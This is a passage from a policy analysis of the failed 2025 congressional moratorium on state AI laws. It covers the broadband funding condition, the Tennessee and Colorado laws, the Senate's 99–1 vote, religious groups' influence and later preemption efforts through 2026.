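Whether that is a real choice depends on the amount at stake. Split evenly among fifty states, the new $500 million comes to $10 million each, which a state could refuse without much difficulty. The whole $42.45 billion BEAD fund comes to about $850 million each. The Supreme Court has made a similar distinction. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), it let Congress withhold five percent of a state's highway money to raise the drinking age. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), it held that Congress could not threaten all of a state's existing Medicaid money to make it expand the program. On Cruz's reading, which put only the new money at risk, the AI condition resembled the highway case. On Cantwell's reading, which put the whole fund at risk, it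 was closer to the Medicaid case. But BEAD is a far smaller part of state finances than Medicaid, and a court might still have upheld the condition.

Tutor made a better objection than coercion, arguing that the condition on broadband money would restrain the states that least worried the moratorium's supporters and leave California free to set rules for everyone else. California, with a budget of about $325 billion, could turn down the money and keep regulating AI, but a conservative state with a $4 billion budget could not.

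Her point exposes a conflict between two of the supporters' replies. If states really could decline the money, as supporters said when they answered the charge of coercion, some would, and the patchwork would remain. The moratorium could create the uniform market supporters promised only if states could not afford to decline.

After the moratorium failed, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that agencies consider a state's "regulatory climate" when awarding discretionary AI funds. The law firm Latham & Watkins compared this approach to the moratorium.

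### The ELVIS Act and Colorado's AI act

Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act of 2024 protects people against unauthorized imitations of their voices. Nashville's musicians wanted it because AI could clone a singer's voice from a few recordings. The act covers simulated voices however they are made, and it allows lawsuits against those who distribute tools whose main purpose is to produce a person's voice or likeness without permission.

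The moratorium would probably have affected some parts of the act more than others. Tennessee could have defended the rule against imitating a voice as generally applicable, since it covers human impersonators as well as computers, but the rule on cloning tools is much closer to a regulation of AI. Cruz's committee insisted that its language preserved state laws on likeness and publicity rights, so even the moratorium's sponsor did not want to be seen suspending the act. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (2025), Blackburn, who represents Tennessee, counted creators among the winners when the Senate dropped the provision.

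Colorado's 2024 act is a harder case for the moratorium's opponents. It requires risk assessments and disclosures for "high-risk" AI, systems that help decide things like who gets a job, medical care or a home. The moratorium would have covered the act under any reading. The Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns for low taxes and light regulation, named Colorado and California as states that should not "regulate AI to death."

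The child-protection argument does not support Colorado's act, and some of the moratorium's conservative opponents would have been glad to see the act blocked. Supporters of the moratorium could also say that civil rights law already forbids employers to discriminate, with or without software. Defenders of the act can reply that a rejected applicant who never learns that an algorithm scored her has little chance of proving discrimination. The 2019 statement supports at least the act's aims. Its signers wrote in Article 5 that people must account for bias in AI and minimize or remove it "through continual human oversight and discretion." A Southern Baptist could agree with that and still think the act's paperwork is a poor way to achieve it.

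The two acts were also at different stages. The ELVIS Act took effect in July 2024, so the moratorium threatened a protection that Tennesseans already had. Colorado's act was not yet in force when the Senate voted, and in August 2025 the state's legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026. Supporters of the moratorium can take the delay as a sign that Colorado legislated too soon. Defenders of state authority can reply that Colorado reconsidered its own law without Congress suspending other states' laws. The delay came after the Senate vote, so it could not have guided senators, and problems with Colorado's act are poor evidence about Tennessee's.

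## How the Senate came to strike the moratorium 99–1

Less than two days before the Senate voted 99–1 against the moratorium, two Republican senators agreed to keep it in a shorter form. By then, state officials had been pressing Congress for more than a month to drop it.

### The officials' letters

Forty state attorneys general wrote to Congress in May. The Senate Commerce Committee reproduced a passage in which they warned that the ban would affect hundreds of existing and pending state laws, some of them many years old. In early June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states sent their own letter. They included 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*, which MacKenzie wrote for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on technology policy. The nonprofit's president, Brad Carson, thought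 there was room to debate overriding "a targeted set of state AI laws" if Congress passed federal rules at the same time.

On June 27, seventeen Republican governors (2025) asked Senate Majority Leader John Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson to remove the provision. They praised the rest of the bill for its tax cuts, welfare changes and border security, and objected only to this "one small portion." The ERLC could have made the same kind of request. The governors cited Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people and Utah's rule that companies disclose when customers are dealing with AI. They overstated their case by writing that Congress would end any state's right to regulate AI "in any way," because the text released two days earlier let a state keep its laws if it took no new broadband money. But they were Republicans who wanted the bill to pass, so Thune could not dismiss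 them as opponents of the president's agenda.

Bill Lee of Tennessee, Marsha Blackburn's home state, was among the signers. Tennessee's attorney general also opposed the moratorium, and on June 18 he had joined Blackburn, Maria Cantwell and Washington's attorney general for an online discussion of its dangers.

If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to strike the provision, they would need four Republicans to reach 51. Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that Blackburn was one of four Republican senators who had vocally opposed it from the start of the Senate debate. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that Republican critics valued the AI laws their own states had passed and disliked the risk to broadband grants.

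Cruz and Thune also had to consider the House, which had approved its own version by a single vote and would vote on whatever the Senate passed. Some members, including Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, now said they would not support the final bill if it contained the AI language.

### What voters told pollsters

The Institute for Family Studies, which signed both child-safety letters against the moratorium, commissioned a YouGov survey of 763 people who had voted in 2024. On June 18, 2025, YouGov asked whether they supported or opposed "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years." Michael Toscano and Grant Bailey reported in the institute's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* that 55 percent were opposed, 18 percent in favor and 27 percent not sure. Trump voters opposed the legislation by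 more than 20 points. Among voters under 35, opponents outnumbered supporters by more than seven to one.

The question described the House version briefly and accurately, but it left out supporters' reasons and the broadband condition. Mentioning competition with China or the promise of a later national standard might have increased support, and mentioning the broadband condition might have reduced it. More than a quarter of voters were unsure, so opinion was probably still unsettled.

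A second poll had similar results, although its sponsor was also a leading opponent of the moratorium. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI* reported that 59 percent of 1,022 voters opposed the provision. Republicans opposed it by 50 percent to 31 percent, and 73 percent of all voters wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. Republican senators therefore had little reason to fear that their own voters would punish them for striking the moratorium, but the polls cannot show that they changed any senator's position.

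### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

On the night of Sunday, June 29, Blackburn and Cruz announced a deal that cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on people's voices and likenesses. The moratorium remained tied to federal broadband funding. Cruz later told the Senate that President Trump had called the deal "a terrific agreement."

Blackburn had worried about Tennessee's ELVIS Act and about laws on child sexual abuse material, and the new exemptions appeared to cover both. But they protected a state law only if it placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A court would have had to decide whether the law belonged to an exempt category and then whether it burdened AI too heavily.

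Suppose a state required companies that offer companion chatbots to interrupt any conversation in which a child mentions suicide and direct the child to a crisis line. This is clearly a child-safety law, but a company could argue that its burden is disproportionate by definition because it falls entirely on AI companies. A general law against encouraging a child to commit suicide would qualify for the exemption more easily because it treats chatbots and people alike, but laws of that kind were already the least exposed to the moratorium.

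More than 130 organizations made this objection in a letter to senators on June 30. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* quotes their argument that many recent state laws "burden AI systems by design," because legislators passed them in response to problems AI had created. The organizations also expected companies to use the vague standard against nearly any state law, including in lawsuits already under way. Americans for Responsible Innovation and EPIC both thought the ELVIS Act, the law Blackburn had most wanted to save, would fail the test. Common Sense Media complained that the two senators had not consulted the group when they wrote the new text.

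No court ever interpreted the test, so the critics were making a prediction. A judge might have weighed the burden on a company against the harm to children and found the chatbot rule proportionate. But the wording made that outcome less secure, because "undue *or* disproportionate" gave a company two ways to win. A state would also have had to defend its law in court before knowing whether the law met the test. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that the resulting litigation could produce a different kind of patchwork, the problem the moratorium's supporters wanted to solve.

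### Why Blackburn withdrew

Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after making it. In a statement that Insurance Journal reported, she called the language "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most." She repeated that Congress should pass its own laws on children's online safety and privacy before blocking state laws.

She was blunter about her colleagues on the Senate floor the next morning, saying, "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology." She listed bills on privacy, digital replicas and creators' rights that Congress had failed to pass while the states were acting. When she withdrew her brief support for the compromise, she returned to the view she had held in May.

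In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children, Creators*, Blackburn (2025) wrote that she thought the Constitution intended states to respond first to a new problem and Congress to later choose the best of their solutions as a national standard if it needs one. This position is narrower than a defense of state authority for its own sake. In 2026 she released her own draft bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which she promoted in *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*.

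### The vote and how to read it

Cantwell and Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced an amendment on June 30 to remove the whole provision. Cantwell then offered the same amendment with Blackburn. Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, also sponsored it, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025).

Shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium. The vote came during a "vote-a-rama," a marathon session in which senators offer one amendment after another to a budget bill. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that senators had by then taken at least 45 votes in the session and that only Blackburn's amendment had passed. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the lone vote to keep the moratorium. He had just announced that he would not run again, and said this gave him the "pure freedom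 to call balls and strikes as I see fit."

Some of the 99 senators who voted to strike the moratorium had supported it. Cruz had written it, defended it for weeks and negotiated a compromise to save it before voting to strike it. On the floor, he partly blamed "outside interests" for the deal's failure. The other Republicans who had backed the provision also voted to strike it, even though the White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks had supported it. Microsoft and Meta had made it a top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

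Once Blackburn had joined the Democrats in opposing the moratorium, its supporters probably expected to lose. Switching sides had few drawbacks, while a senator who voted to keep the moratorium would have gained nothing and would have had to explain the vote to a governor, an attorney general and voters who mostly opposed the measure.

The number of Republicans willing to strike the provision while the result was still in doubt would be a better measure of opinion than the final vote. If Andrews's four were the only ones, the amendment would have had 51 votes with Blackburn and 50 without her, and an amendment fails on a tie. The number may have been higher, since objections to the compromise were still arriving on June 30. Even so, the Senate was probably split much more closely than 99 to 1, and one senator's change of mind may have decided the outcome. The Markup's *State AI regulations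 safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) also attributed the outcome to a small group of Republicans and a united Democratic Party.

### What credit religious groups can claim

The leaders of the effort gave most of the public credit to state officials. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, from Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee, named 17 governors, 40 attorneys general, and organizations "from the Heritage Foundation to the Center for American Progress." It did not name a church, a denomination or a religious coalition. Blackburn also credited the governors and attorneys general, but counted 37 attorneys general, not 40.

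The order of events also makes it hard to argue that the June 23 letter from religious leaders was decisive. Blackburn opposed the moratorium a month before the letter and agreed to the compromise six days after it. Whatever changed her mind happened between the night of June 29 and the end of the next day. The objections that reached senators in those hours came mainly from child-safety, consumer and labor groups. The objectors included one church body, the Media Justice Ministry of the United Church of Christ, a liberal Protestant denomination. It opposed the compromise along with much of the rest of the bill, so it is unlikely to have had special influence with Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican.

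Religious conservatives may have had a less direct influence. The Institute for Family Studies and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation both signed the June 30 letter, and Blackburn said she withdrew to protect vulnerable people, a reason close to theirs. They helped make opposition respectable on the right. But many other groups were making the same argument, and neither Blackburn nor Cantwell credited these two groups with the outcome.

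The ERLC can claim even less credit for the vote. Its annual report described its work on Planned Parenthood in detail, including weekly strategy meetings with other anti-abortion groups, letters to named committees and visits to Washington by Southern Baptist pastors, who lobbied alongside the staff. There is no similar account of work on the moratorium, and no senator is known to have mentioned the ERLC in connection with the vote.

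### Attempts to revive preemption

By mid-November 2025, House Republican leaders were again considering preemption, this time in the annual defense bill, as the Center for American Progress noted. Trump publicly called for "one Federal Standard." Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas objected, as did more than 200 state legislators. A new Institute for Family Studies survey, *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3 to 1*, found that 57 percent of voters opposed adding the measure to a military spending bill and 19 percent supported it, nearly the same split as in June.

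In their November 24 letter, the Word & Wisdom coalition's 43 faith leaders (2025) cited the 99–1 vote as a reason not to try to pass a moratorium again, in the defense bill "or any other legislative vehicle." Toscano signed this time, as did Mat Staver, founder of Liberty Counsel, a conservative Christian legal group. No one from the ERLC is on the list of signers.

In early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, announced that the defense bill would not include preemption. MacKenzie, in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, listed faith leaders among the groups that had opposed the measure, along with parents, state lawmakers, unions and whistleblowers. That is more recognition than religious groups received in July, but it comes from an organization that had publicized their letter. Scalise said only that the defense bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit" and that leaders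 were "looking at other places," according to The Washington Stand's *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025).

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11. A president cannot cancel state laws by order, as Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"* (2025) explained, so Trump instead told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD money not needed for building networks, which brought back a version of the broadband condition the Senate had removed. His plan for a future federal standard would leave states free to act on child safety, data centers and their own use of AI, according to Moore & Van Allen's *White House Executive Order*.

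MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reported that the threat led Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills, even though the Commerce Department missed its deadline for listing the laws it considered onerous. Nationally, the number of state AI bills kept rising. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 act with a weaker law based on notices to consumers. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the original, but no court had ruled yet.

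Proposals in Congress became narrower. On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, who had defended the 2025 moratorium, released a draft bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would preempt state laws for three years instead of ten. The draft covered state laws on AI development, as GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported, so a state could still have regulated how a landlord or employer uses AI. This answered one of the better objections to the 2025 text, which had not distinguished between developing AI and using it.

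The draft did not satisfy the states. *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), from the office of Senator Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, announced a letter opposing it from 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent. The legislators argued that the draft would block state laws on training AI with copyrighted works or child abuse material, and that companies would use it in court against laws it was not meant to cover.

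Obernolte and Trahan have also sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which is narrower still. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable laws, protections for minors and rules for businesses that use AI. On November 19, 2026, Trahan proposed going further with "floor preemption," under which federal law would set a minimum and any more protective state law would stand. The 2025 moratorium would have done nearly the reverse, since it mainly targeted the strictest state laws. Under floor preemption, it would be difficult to decide which laws are more protective, since a state might demand faster incident reports than the federal law but from fewer companies.

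As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law preempting state AI regulation. In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict, but EPIC disputes the agency's authority to do this. Democrats take control of the House in January, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that the leading House bill is being rewritten to protect stronger state rules.

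### The ERLC under Evan Lenow

The ERLC is not known to have taken a public position on any of these later proposals.

The trustees elected Lenow in April 2026. Carpenter (2026), in *Lenow introduced during ERLC annual meeting report*, described Lenow's first appearance before messengers as president, that June in Orlando. Obernolte and Trahan had released their draft five days earlier. Southern Baptist leaders were discussing AI that week, but as a question for churches. Waggoner (2026), in *Lifeway, SBC Leaders Respond to Research Findings with AI in Christian Ministry*, reported that Lifeway, the SBC's publishing arm, had led work on a new statement to guide pastors in using AI. If Lenow wants the ERLC to take a side on preemption, the agency's 2027 policy agenda would be an obvious place to do it.
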